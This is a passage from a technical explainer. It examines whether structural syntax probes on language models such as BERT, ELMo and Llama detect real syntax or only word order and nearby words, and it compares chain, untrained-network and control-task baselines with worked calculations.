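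In Llama, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so a sentence's full length is only certain to be available from its closing punctuation mark onward. The vector of the third word cannot record whether the sentence will have 5 words or 50, although the model may be able to estimate it. In BERT, every word's vector can contain the length of the whole sentence. In both kinds of model, a word's own position is available and sets a minimum for the length, since a word at position 25 must belong to a sentence of at least 25 words.

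## How a probe could score well from word order alone

A structural probe can exploit word order only if the vectors contain it in a form that the matrix B can turn into distances. A probe that uses position alone scores about as well as the chain baseline. With a little information about word classes or neighbouring words, it could score well above that baseline.

### Where models hold position

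Attention alone takes no account of the order of its input, so a model needs another source of position information. GPT-2 and BERT both add a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. BERT also adds a segment vector, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts, as *Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings* (2020) explains. All the words in a single sentence share a segment vector, so it largely cancels when the probe subtracts one word's vector from another's, but the position vectors differ and do not cancel.

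GPT-J and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, use rotary encoding instead. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying a vector computed from one with a vector computed from the other. Rotary encoding first rotates each of these vectors through angles proportional to its token's position, so the result depends on the difference between the angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that the rotations are never applied to the running vectors that a probe reads. Attention can still add positional information to those running vectors. Llama-2-7B also uses rotary encoding, and Moon and colleagues could predict from its vectors how many tokens it had produced.

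| Model | How position enters | Best UUAS on development data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Learned vector added to the input | 81.5% |
| GPT-2-base | Learned vector added to the input | 77.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Relative position, inside attention | 78.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | Rotation, inside attention | 78.3% |
| ModernBERT-base | Rotation, inside attention | 76.2% |

These scores, from Vigneaux and colleagues, show no consistent advantage for models with position vectors in the input. BERT does best, but GPT-2 does slightly worse than two of the three models without such vectors. The models also differ in size and training, which could hide a small effect.

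Position is easier to recover from some models' learned position vectors than from others. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, used linear regression to predict each of 512 positions from its vector. The average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and 34.14 for BERT. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 128, so BERT's vectors do contain information about position, but BERT's error is still longer than most sentences. BERT's vectors for nearby positions are similar, and Wang and Chen infer that they mainly encode local position. They suggest this is because BERT is trained to fill in missing words, and the nearest words on both sides are often enough to do that.

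A structural probe has an easier task than this regression. It needs only the first 50 or so positions and trains on all of them, whereas Wang and Chen tested their regression on positions it had not been trained on. If 50 position vectors are linearly independent, which is possible in 768 dimensions, some linear map sends them to any 50 chosen points. But the same map also acts on the token vectors, so it can isolate position only to the extent that position and word identity occupy different directions.

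### Linear distance from a position code

Suppose that part of each word's vector is a simple position code uᵢ, with i ones followed by zeros. The codes for positions 2 and 5 in a seven-word sentence are 1100000 and 1111100, which differ in three places. In general, uᵢ − uⱼ has |i − j| entries equal to 1 or −1, and the rest are zero, so

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = |i − j| and ‖uᵢ‖² = i

If B copies the code and ignores the rest of the vector, the distance probe's output is exactly the linear distance. Neighbouring words are at distance 1 and all other pairs are at 2 or more, so the minimum spanning tree is the chain. The depth probe's output is the word's position, which ranks the words in the same order as the chain baseline does.

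An even simpler code is a single number that rises by 1 with each word, stored along one direction of the vector. The probe's squared distance between words i and j is then (i − j)², so words 1, 2 and 3 positions apart get predicted distances of 1, 4 and 9. The spanning tree is still the chain, and squaring does not change the ranking of the distances, so both codes get the same UUAS and distance Spearman as the chain baseline.

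The training loss differs between the codes because tree distances grow much more slowly than (i − j)². A probe could reduce its loss by learning distances that rise steeply at first and then level off. As long as these distances keep rising with linear distance, the predicted tree is still a chain linking each word to the next.

A probe that uses only position must predict the same distance between the second and fifth words of every sentence. It therefore gives all sentences of the same length the same tree, so position alone cannot explain a UUAS of 79.8%.

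### The chain as a special case of the tree code

The code of ones and zeros is an example of a construction that gives each edge of a tree its own perpendicular step of length 1. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that this construction can represent any tree of n words exactly in n − 1 dimensions.

The table shows this construction for the example sentence's Universal Dependencies tree and for the chain, in which each word's "head" is the word before it.

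| Word | Code for the true tree | Code for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The | 110000 | 000000 |
| keys | 010000 | 100000 |
| to | 011010 | 110000 |
| the | 010110 | 111000 |
| cabinet | 010010 | 111100 |
| are | 000001 | 111110 |
| big | 000000 | 111111 |

The squared distance between two words is the number of places in which their codes differ. In the true tree's code, "keys" and "big" differ in one place, and "cabinet" and "are" differ in three. In the chain's code, the first pair differs in five places and the second in one. A word's depth is the number of ones in its code. The chain's code is the earlier position code without its first entry.

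The structural probe's geometry can therefore represent syntax and word order equally well. A good fit to squared distances shows only that the vectors contain something close to a tree, which could be the chain of adjacent words. The vectors added at each edge do not have to be exactly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so adding a random vector at each edge gives approximately the right distances.

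They also found evidence against a purely positional code in BERT-large. After applying a structural probe, they averaged the squared edge lengths for each grammatical relation and got about 1.2 for both verb particles and adverbial clauses, and about 2.5 for both fixed multiword expressions and parataxis. These averages do not follow linear distance. Vigneaux and colleagues found that multiword expressions, like particles, almost always join neighbouring words, whereas adverbial clauses and parataxis have some of the longest edges. A probe that used only position would have put adverbial clauses much farther from their heads than particles from theirs.

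### Beating the chain with word class

A linear probe can do better than the chain by combining each word's position with whether it is a determiner, such as "the". Suppose B maps each word to two numbers. The first is the word's position, plus 0.25 if it is a determiner. The second is √3 for determiners and 0 for other words. This map is linear if position and word class each have a direction in the vectors.

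In the example sentence, keys–to, cabinet–are and are–big are all at distance 1. "The" is at (1.25, √3) and "keys" is at (2, 0), so their squared distance is 0.75² + 3 = 3.56, and the–cabinet has the same value. The squared distance is 2² = 4 for to–cabinet and 1.25² + 3 = 4.56 for to–the. The spanning tree consists of the first six of these pairs. Moving determiners off the line lets "to" connect directly to "cabinet" instead of through "the", and the small shift to the right attaches each determiner to the noun after it.

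Under Universal Dependencies, four of the six edges are correct, compared with three for the chain. Under Stanford Dependencies, five are correct, because keys–to is a true edge, and only keys–big is missing. One sentence cannot show how well the rule would do on a corpus, and the rule would wrongly attach "the" to "old" in "the old cabinet". But a probe can evidently score fairly well with very little grammar.

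### Neighbouring words in a single vector

A probe could correct more of the chain's errors if each word's vector also identified the neighbouring words. A common argument for probes that take one word at a time is that they cannot work out relations between words, so the model must already have done so. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) object that attention may only have copied the neighbouring words into the vector.

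Kunz and Kuhlmann trained classifiers to predict a nearby word from a single vector, and compared the results for BERT-base and ELMo. Each classifier predicted the word at one offset, from three words to the left to three to the right. The data came from the English Web Treebank, with 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible words. The classifiers had one hidden layer of 64 units, and the results were averaged over five training runs.

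| Word to name | BERT-base, best layer | ELMo, first contextual layer | ELMo, context-free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% (layer 3) | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% (layer 2) | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| Two words away | 24.2% (layer 6) | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Three words away | 14.7% (layer 4 or 5) | 12.8% | 5.6% |

The last two rows average the left and right sides. BERT's context-free layer gave accuracies of 6% to 12%. These are well above zero because a word helps predict its neighbours, as "of" helps predict a following "the". The contextual vectors clearly contain much more information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these figures as conservative because a classifier gets no credit for predicting a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which would often be almost as useful for parsing.

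From these results they formulate the context-only hypothesis, which is that a probe learns its task only from the identity of the words neighbouring each word. They propose it as a kind of null hypothesis, without claiming that it is true. They argue that a study should be able to reject it before concluding that vectors encode linguistic structure, and that the usual baselines are not enough to do so.

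The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why probes for word class tend to do best in lower layers and probes for sentence structure in middle layers. Many researchers compare this well-known pattern to the stages of a traditional language-processing system. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest instead that word class depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, which are easiest to read in low layers, while parsing needs information about more distant words, which is easiest to read in middle layers. Hewitt and Manning's probe did best at the seventh layer of BERT-base, which fits both explanations.

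### From neighbouring words to a tree

A probe can compute linear distance from neighbouring words even if the vectors contain no position code. Suppose each word has a fixed vector of length 1, perpendicular to the fixed vectors of all other words, and no word repeats in the sentence. Suppose also that the probe receives, for each word, the sum of the fixed vectors for that word and the r words on either side. When the probe subtracts one sum from another, the words that both windows share cancel. Away from the ends of the sentence, a linear distance of d leaves d words from each window, so the squared distance between the sums is 2d. Once the windows no longer overlap, it stays at 2(2r + 1).

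Half of this equals the linear distance up to 2r + 1 and is constant beyond that. It requires only a linear map and would work in models with rotary encoding, provided attention had copied each word's neighbours into its vector.

The probe could then use the identities of neighbouring words to correct the chain. In the example sentence, a probe with access to three words on each side could learn that "the" attaches to the noun after it, that "to the cabinet" forms a phrase attached to the noun before it, and that "are" attaches to a following adjective. These rules give five of the six edges in the Universal Dependencies tree. The sixth connects "keys" and "big", which are five positions apart, so neither is in the other's window. If the probe used position to choose this last edge, it would wrongly connect "cabinet" and "are".

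Most edges are short enough for such rules. The distribution that Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho fitted to their 20 languages implies that about 84% of edges join words at most three positions apart, more than the 79.8% that Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered. The 84% is only a rough upper limit on the share of edges that three words of context could explain. Some short edges depend on the rest of the sentence, and the classifiers identified a word three positions away only 14.7% of the time.

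### The limits of a linear probe

The rules above depend on combinations of words, which are harder for a structural probe to detect than for Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifiers. On BERT-base, each classifier reduces 768 numbers to 64, as a 64-dimensional structural probe does. It then applies a non-linear step, which allows a hidden unit to respond only when two features occur together, and uses about 530,000 further weights to identify the word.

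A linear map can only add up the effects of separate features. Shifting a determiner one and a half positions to the right whenever an adjective follows it would fix "the old cabinet", but a linear map would have to apply the same shift to every word that precedes an adjective. In "Dogs chase old cats", this would move "chase" from position 2 to 3.5, farther from "dogs" than "old" is, so the probe would attach the subject to the adjective.

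The structural probe does square its output, so it has some ability to combine features. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, writes the squared distance as (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀA(hᵢ − hⱼ), where A = BᵀB. This expands to a sum of terms that each multiply two entries of hᵢ − hⱼ, so the probe can respond to pairs of features but not directly to three together. The predicted distance also depends only on the difference between the two vectors, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) emphasises. Two pairs of words with the same difference therefore get the same predicted distance, even if different rules apply to the words.

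How much these limits matter in practice is uncertain. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) replaced hidden-layer probes for several linguistic features with linear ones and found that accuracy generally fell only slightly. If attention has already computed a useful combination of neighbouring words, a linear probe only has to extract the result. But a combination such as "noun inside a prepositional phrase" is already syntactic information, so the context-only hypothesis would no longer fully describe what the probe uses.

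*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) gave the structural probe more ways to combine features without enlarging B. On multilingual BERT, a polynomial version raised UUAS from 58.0% to 59.7% in English and from 48.5% to 54.4% in Tamil, but lowered it in Basque, Finnish, Korean and Turkish. The linear probe's inability to combine features therefore did not consistently lower its scores.

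Another version, based on a bell-shaped function of distance, improved UUAS in all six languages, and White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly. However, for any given B, this version's distances always increase with the linear probe's, so both produce the same spanning tree. The gain must therefore come from training that finds a better B.

Kunz and Kuhlmann do not accept a probe's simplicity as a safeguard, because nobody has proved that a given probe is too weak to learn parsing from neighbouring words. They also trained probes on small amounts of data to decide whether one word is the head of another, using vectors from either BERT's context-free layer or its sixth layer. With up to 512 training examples, the context-free vectors gave higher accuracy. If the sixth layer stored the tree in an easily accessible form, its advantage should have been greatest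 when data were scarce. They suspect that probes first learn simple cues such as determiners, which are easier to recognise in context-free vectors.

### Later work on the context-only hypothesis

Later studies have examined parts of the hypothesis, but none seems to have tested it directly by giving a structural probe only the identities of neighbouring words. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024) repeated the neighbour experiment on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with linear probes, for offsets from three tokens back to one ahead. At the last token of a name or a word made of several tokens, information about that token and the preceding ones disappeared rapidly in the early layers, an effect not seen at other tokens.

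These results suggest that a linear probe can recover neighbouring tokens from recent models, but the models do not preserve every token equally well. For example, they appear to replace the separate tokens of "Neil Young" with a representation of the whole name. Recovering one token also takes a much larger probe. A linear map from Llama-2-7B's vectors to its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, compared with about 49,000 in a 64-dimensional structural probe on BERT-base.

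Vigneaux and colleagues come closest to applying the hypothesis to structural probes. Accuracy was highest for relations with largely fixed wording, such as multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, but much lower for these relations in a model trained on shuffled text. They suggest that models may learn such relations by detecting familiar word sequences. This would make the context-only explanation plausible for some relations, but it would remain uncertain for others, such as the link between a subject and a distant verb.

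## Baselines that know word order but no syntax

To find out how much of a language model's probe score comes from word order, researchers train the same probe on vectors that contain simple cues but no learned syntax, and compare the scores. Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines. One is a chain that links each word to the next and needs no probe. The other three start from ELMo's context-free word vectors.

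### The four baselines of 2019

| Input | UUAS | Distance Spearman | Root accuracy | Depth Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (LINEAR) | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| Context-free word vectors (ELMO0) | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Distance-weighted average (DECAY0) | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained network (PROJ0) | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
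| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |

The chain baseline uses the order of the words but ignores which words they are. A probe that beats it by a wide margin must be using more than position, but that could be something as simple as a rule for determiners.

The context-free vectors keep word identity and remove order. A probe on them does better than random trees, which would get about 10% of the edges in a 20-word sentence, because some kinds of words are more likely than others to share an edge. But if a word occurs twice, both occurrences have the same vector. In "Put the keys in the cabinet", the probe has to predict a distance of 0 between the two determiners, so the spanning tree joins them and one of its five edges is wrong. A score above this baseline shows that the vectors being tested contain information about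 the sentence besides its list of words, but that information could be just word order.

The distance-weighted average restores some of that order. It replaces each word's vector with an average of all the context-free vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word. Far from the ends of a long sentence, the word itself gets a third of the total weight, each neighbour a sixth, and each word two positions away a twelfth. If the context-free vectors were perpendicular and equally long, and no word occurred twice, the squared distances between the averages for words 1, 2, 3 and 4 positions apart would be in the ratio 1 : 2.25 : 3.25 : 3.94, levelling off at 5. The averages therefore contain information about linear distance, even without a position code, and about the neighbouring words.

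Even so, the probe's UUAS on these averages is only 2.8 points above the chain, and its depth scores are no better than with the context-free vectors. Hewitt and Manning take the low scores of these two baselines as evidence that their probe cannot learn to parse from just any informative vectors. The averages may score low partly because their weights ignore direction. Every word has the same vector in "dogs chase cats" as in "cats chase dogs", so the probe cannot learn that "the" attaches to the noun after it rather than the one before.

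The untrained network passes context-free vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions. Each word's vector then contains traces of the words before it and, separately, of the words after it. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees their probe produced from these vectors were mostly simple deviations from a chain linking each word to the next. A rule that moves determiners off this chain would produce similar trees.

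Only the baseline's recurrent layer is untrained. Its word vectors come from the trained ELMo and carry information about word class, which makes the baseline harder to beat. Its probe is also larger, because Hewitt and Manning allowed B to be a full square matrix, which has just over a million parameters for the untrained network and about 590,000 for BERT-base. A bigger probe therefore cannot explain BERT-base's higher score. Word identity, word order and a random mixture of nearby words cannot fully explain it either, although a better mixture still could.

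### How much of the score remains

One way to express what remains is the share of the baseline's missing edges that the language model makes up. For BERT-base, the shares relative to the chain and to the untrained network are

(79.8 − 48.9) / (100 − 48.9) ≈ 60%

(79.8 − 59.8) / (100 − 59.8) ≈ 50%

The corresponding figures are 55% and 43% for ELMo, and 66% and 56% for BERT-large. BERT-base scores 30.9 percentage points above the chain, and the untrained network scores 10.9 points above it. About a third of BERT-base's advantage over the chain therefore requires no trained contextual layers.

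These are net figures. If BERT-base misses some edges that the untrained network finds, it must find more than 20 points' worth of new ones. The shares are also calculated from a maximum score of 100%, which is probably too high because some attachments are arbitrary and annotators make mistakes. If the real maximum were 95%, BERT-base would close 57% of the gap left by the untrained network instead of 50%.

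The untrained network is most comparable to ELMo because it has the same kind of layer, with random weights. BERT differs from the untrained network in architecture, training data and having been trained at all, so its 50% reflects more than the effect of training.

### The smaller margin in distance Spearman

BERT-base's distance Spearman is only 0.12 higher than the untrained network's (0.85 against 0.73), partly because the untrained network already scores high. This lead is 44% of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score, slightly less than the 50% for UUAS.

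The baseline is high because word order and word identity both help to rank distances, in different ways. A word with no dependents is one edge farther from every other word than its head is. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", "cabinet" is 1 edge from "keys", 2 from "big" and 3 from "are", while the determiner before it is 2, 3 and 4 edges from those words. Determiners rarely have dependents, so a probe can improve its rankings by predicting larger distances for all of them, even if it does not identify which noun each one belongs to.

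A rough calculation suggests that these two cues are enough to explain the untrained network's score. If two cues are uncorrelated, their best linear combination has a correlation equal to the square root of the sum of their squared correlations. The chain has a distance Spearman of 0.58 and the context-free vectors have 0.44, which gives

√(0.58² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.73

This is also the untrained network's score. The exact match is partly luck, because the formula applies to a single set of pairs, while the reported scores are averages over many sentences.

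Distance Spearman is also insensitive to some errors that lower UUAS. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a parser with the same kind of matrix as the structural probe and recomputed all distances from the trees that the parser and the probe predicted. The average difference in distance Spearman over nine languages was then only 0.0006, although the parser had a higher UUAS in seven of them. Adjacent layers of one model can also rank differently on the two measures. Layer 16 of BERT-large has a lower UUAS than layer 15 (81.7% against 82.5%) but a slightly higher distance Spearman (0.87 against 0.86).

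### An untrained transformer in 11 languages

A closer baseline for BERT is a BERT with random weights. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) used one for 11 languages in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They replaced the weights of all the contextual layers with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and kept the trained token and position vectors. The last column below gives multilingual BERT's improvement over the better baseline in each language, as a share of the edges that baseline misses.

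| Language | Chain | Untrained transformer | Multilingual BERT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1% | 49.8% | 72.8% | 37% |
| Farsi | 52.6% | 43.2% | 70.7% | 38% |
| Chinese | 44.2% | 41.1% | 66.3% | 40% |
| Indonesian | 55.2% | 53.2% | 74.4% | 43% |
| French | 46.4% | 61.2% | 81.3% | 52% |
| English | 41.5% | 57.4% | 80.1% | 53% |
| German | 42.8% | 55.2% | 83.4% | 63% |
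| Mean of all 11 | 47.9% | 52.9% | 76.8% | 49% |

The result of about one half therefore holds on average for a multilingual BERT-base, with a different untrained baseline and annotation scheme, but it varies considerably between languages. Arabic and Indonesian, which had the shortest dependencies in the comparison by Futrell and colleagues, have the highest chain scores. The English chain scores 7.4 points lower here than on the Penn Treebank. Universal Dependencies attaches prepositions to the following noun, which would explain at least part of the drop, though the texts also differ.

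The untrained transformer has a lower UUAS than the chain in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Indonesian. This is odd, because its input includes position vectors, and a probe that recovered word order from them would match the chain. The likely reason is that the probe trains on the distances between all pairs of words, not only on edges. The untrained transformer has a higher distance Spearman than the chain in all 11 languages.

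A baseline can score lower than its cues would allow, and comparing a trained model with it then exaggerates what training contributes. Chi and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring improvement over the better of two baselines in each language. The improvement averages 22 points of UUAS.

The untrained transformer probably also contains less information about neighbouring words than the untrained recurrent network does. A recurrent layer passes information from one word to the next, so it represents nearby words most strongly. There is no particular reason for attention with random weights to favour them. If a probe does better on a trained model than on the untrained transformer, that is good evidence against an explanation based on word identity and position, but weaker evidence against one based on neighbouring words.

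### Newer models and other baselines

Newer models have not widened the margin. In the five models that Vigneaux and colleagues tested in 2026, the best UUAS ranged from 76.2% for ModernBERT to 81.5% for BERT-base, the oldest of the BERT-type models. They used the same treebank and annotation scheme as Hewitt and Manning, but several details differ:

- The scores come from the development data, on which they also chose the best point in each network.
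- They used 64-dimensional probes throughout.
- They gave the models natural-looking text, without the treebank's special symbols and spacing, and matched tokens to words by a new method.
- They also probed vectors partway through a layer. BERT-base's best result comes from the eighth layer, after attention but before the feed-forward network.

BERT-base appears in both studies and scores 1.7 points higher in the later one, which gives some idea of how much experimental details affect the scores. The 2026 study compares only trained models, so calculating how far they improve on a baseline requires the 2019 chain score of 48.9%. The five models close between 53% and 64% of the gap between that score and 100%. The untrained network from 2019 is a poor substitute for untrained versions of these models. GPT-J-6B, for example, has vectors of 4,096 numbers and processes text in one direction only.

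Vector size alone can affect a baseline's performance, at least when training data are scarce. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained classifiers on ELMo's vectors to name the grammatical relation between two words. When they doubled the length of the context-free vectors by repeating the same numbers, these vectors outperformed the contextual ones with up to about 2,000 training examples. With all the data, the repetition made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the contextual vectors were well ahead at 85.7%.

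Diego-Simón and colleagues used two further baselines for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The first is the squared distance between two words' raw activations, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², without a matrix B. The raw vectors still contain whatever syntax the model encodes, so this baseline removes only the probe's training. If a trained probe beats it, the training has picked out directions that fit the tree better than the whole vectors do, though those directions could still encode position. Trained probes did better overall, but raw activations were about as accurate for words attached to a head ten edges below the root and for adjacent subjects and verbs in some constructed sentences.

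The second baseline predicts the linear distance plus a random number:

|i − j| + εᵢⱼ

If the noise is always smaller than half a position in either direction, neighbouring words are closer than any other pair, and the spanning tree is the chain. The baseline then finds every edge between neighbours and none of the longer ones, so a probe beats it on longer edges by finding any of them. Larger noise occasionally links more distant words at random. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that trained probes perform far better than this baseline, but this rules out little more than beating the chain would.

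### Control tasks

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained vectors and changes the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks to separate what a representation contains from what a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the real task is to predict word class, the control task might label "keys" as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

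The control task for finding a word's head randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for probes on ELMo's first contextual layer. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a learned matrix.

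| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Word class | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer learned random attachment rules slightly better than real grammar. Its accuracy of 92.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors contain the tree. For word class, the linear probe was almost as accurate as the larger one and memorised far less, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

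Control tasks do not, however, test for reliance on word order. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", for example, a rule that attaches every word to the next one finds the correct head for three of the six words that have one. On the control task, it could be right only for "are", whose next word is also the last in the sentence, and only if the random rule for "are" was "attach to the last word". The chance of that is one in three, so the expected control accuracy is about 6% and the selectivity about 44 points. The next-word rule uses no syntax, but it would appear far more selective than any probe in the table.

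High selectivity in a syntactic probe rules out memorised words as the main explanation for its accuracy, but not linear distance. Some descriptions of control tasks ignore this limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as complementary to baselines with random representations. Their control task for heads lets words attach to themselves, so it does not define a tree and would give the structural probe no tree distances to learn.

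Two later papers question control tasks even as a measure of memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution has no learned parameters and simply looks up each word's label in the training data, guessing the most common label for unseen words. The paper also objects that such a task removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe's capacity, because some vectors make the word easier to recognise.

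### The objection that no baseline isolates syntax

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of these baselines can show that a probe has found linguistic structure. They consider untrained networks a stronger baseline than random targets or context-free vectors, because an untrained network can mix in the same context as the trained one. But we can attribute the difference in score to syntax only if we know that the two sets of vectors are otherwise equivalent. Training could also make the vectors preserve information about neighbouring words more accurately, or about different neighbouring words. A probe that relied only on those words, as their context-only hypothesis proposes, would then do better on the trained network.

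They ask whether this explains BERT's advantage over ELMo. BERT-base's vectors identified the next word much more reliably than ELMo's, but more distant words only slightly more reliably. BERT-base's UUAS is also only 2.8 points higher than ELMo's. The comparison is therefore compatible with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The 2019 baselines partly answer this. The distance-weighted average and the untrained network both contain traces of neighbouring words, but a probe with around a million parameters still recovered less than 60% of the edges from them. The presence of nearby words in a vector is therefore not enough to explain BERT's score. If the score depends on those words, BERT must store them in a form that is much easier for a linear probe to use, as Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest it may.

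A better reply would change the comparison. *Conditional probing* (2021) distinguishes two ways of using a baseline. Let I(φ → Y) be the amount by which the model's vectors φ reduce a probe's uncertainty about the answer Y, and let B now stand for the baseline's vectors. Subtracting the baseline's score from the model's score estimates

I(φ → Y) − I(B → Y)

Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline's vectors together with the model's, and another on the baseline's vectors padded with zeros. The difference between them estimates

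I(φ → Y | B)

which is the information that the model adds to the baseline. The two can differ greatly. If the baseline and the model each identified half the edges, but different halves, subtraction would give zero even though the model contributed half the tree.

Including the exact identities of the neighbouring words in baseline B could test the context-only hypothesis. Both probes would then have access to those words, so a model could not gain an advantage merely by encoding them more accurately. No study seems to have run this test on a structural probe.

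Even a positive result would not settle whether the model's vectors encode syntax, because they could add information for a linear probe simply because attention had already combined neighbouring words. That combination would be syntactic if it encoded that "to the cabinet" modifies "keys", but not if it encoded only that "to the" is a common sequence.

The objection is much weaker for edges between non-adjacent words, such as keys–big, because a probe would need other information to recover them reliably.

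## Holding linear distance constant in ordinary text

Comparing a probe's total score with a baseline's cannot show which of the probe's correct edges depend on word order. Researchers have therefore tried to control for linear distance in ordinary text, either by comparing only words that are equally far apart or by removing the effect of distance statistically. These methods estimate different things. Most recent results come from the simplest method, which scores true edges separately by length.

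### Scoring each distance separately

For each linear distance d, one can compute two scores:

recall(d) = correct predicted edges of length d / true edges of length d

precision(d) = correct predicted edges of length d / all predicted edges of length d

Studies that report accuracy at a given distance usually mean recall, which is UUAS restricted to true edges of that length. The chain baseline has a recall of 100% at distance 1 and 0% at every other distance. Its precision at distance 1 equals its UUAS, 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, because it predicts as many edges as the true tree contains.

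These figures set a minimum for BERT-base's recall on longer edges. The chain finds every edge between neighbouring words and no others, so these edges make up 48.9% of the total. Even if BERT-base's probe found all of them, the other 30.9 points of its UUAS would have to come from the 51.1% of edges that are longer. The probe therefore recovers at least 60% of the longer edges.

Comparing pairs of words at the same linear distance is a stricter test. The example sentence has six pairs of adjacent words, with tree distances of 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 1. A probe that used only linear distance would predict the same value for all six. If a probe regularly predicts a smaller distance for pairs like "are big" than for pairs like "cabinet are", it must be using other information. That information could still be word class or the identity of nearby words, which this comparison does not hold constant.

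### Partial correlation

Partial correlation applies the same idea to all pairs of words at once. It estimates how closely predicted and true tree distances agree after removing the part of each that linear distance predicts. Let x be the predicted tree distance, y the true tree distance and z the linear distance. Then

r(x, y | z) = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²))

As an invented example, suppose that predicted and true distances have a correlation of 0.85, true and linear distances 0.58, and predicted and linear distances 0.65. The partial correlation is

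(0.85 − 0.65 × 0.58) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.58²)) ≈ 0.76

so most of the agreement would remain. If the predictions were just linear distance plus unrelated noise, r(x, y) would equal r(x, z) times r(y, z), and the partial correlation would be zero.

The values 0.85 and 0.58 match the distance Spearman that Hewitt and Manning report for BERT-base and the chain. They do not report the third correlation, but it cannot change the conclusion much. With the other two fixed, the partial correlation is lowest when the third is 0.58/0.85, or about 0.68, and its value there is

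√((0.85² − 0.58²) / (1 − 0.58²)) ≈ 0.76

Linear distance alone therefore cannot explain BERT-base's distance Spearman. The calculation is approximate because the formula applies to a single set of word pairs, while the published scores are averages over many sentences.

A high partial correlation is not evidence of learned syntax, because an untrained network can have one too. Hewitt and Manning's untrained network has a distance Spearman correlation of 0.73, and the same formula gives it a partial correlation of at least 0.54. Its vectors contain information about word class, which controlling for linear distance does not remove.

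Partial correlation also removes only the straight-line part of a relationship, or of the relationship between ranks if the correlations are Spearman's. In the example sentence, the average tree distance rises with linear distance and then falls. A probe that had learned such a curve could keep some of its score after the correction even if it used only position.

### Conditional probing

Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline's vectors and measures how much the model's vectors add, instead of correcting the score afterwards. *Conditional probing* tested the method in 2021 on ELMo and RoBERTa, with context-free word vectors as the baseline. In one task, the probe had to name the grammatical relation between each word and its head, but did not have to find the head.

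On this task, subtracting the baseline's score suggested that ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.99 bits of information and its second layer 0.81. Conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87, which narrows the gap between the layers from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. For word class, the gap fell from 0.04 to 0.02. In RoBERTa's later layers, conditional probing showed that the decline in information about word class was limited to the part already available in the input. A probe's score can therefore drop from one layer to the next because word identity is lost, even if all the information about context remains.

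These experiments controlled for word identity rather than position. Controlling for linear distance would require a position code as the baseline, such as the code of ones and zeros that makes a structural probe produce the chain. Using this baseline would probably give much the same result as subtracting the chain's score. BERT's vectors already contain position, so adding the code to them should hardly raise the probe's UUAS, which would stay about 31 points above the UUAS from the code alone.

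### Probing for syntax and position together

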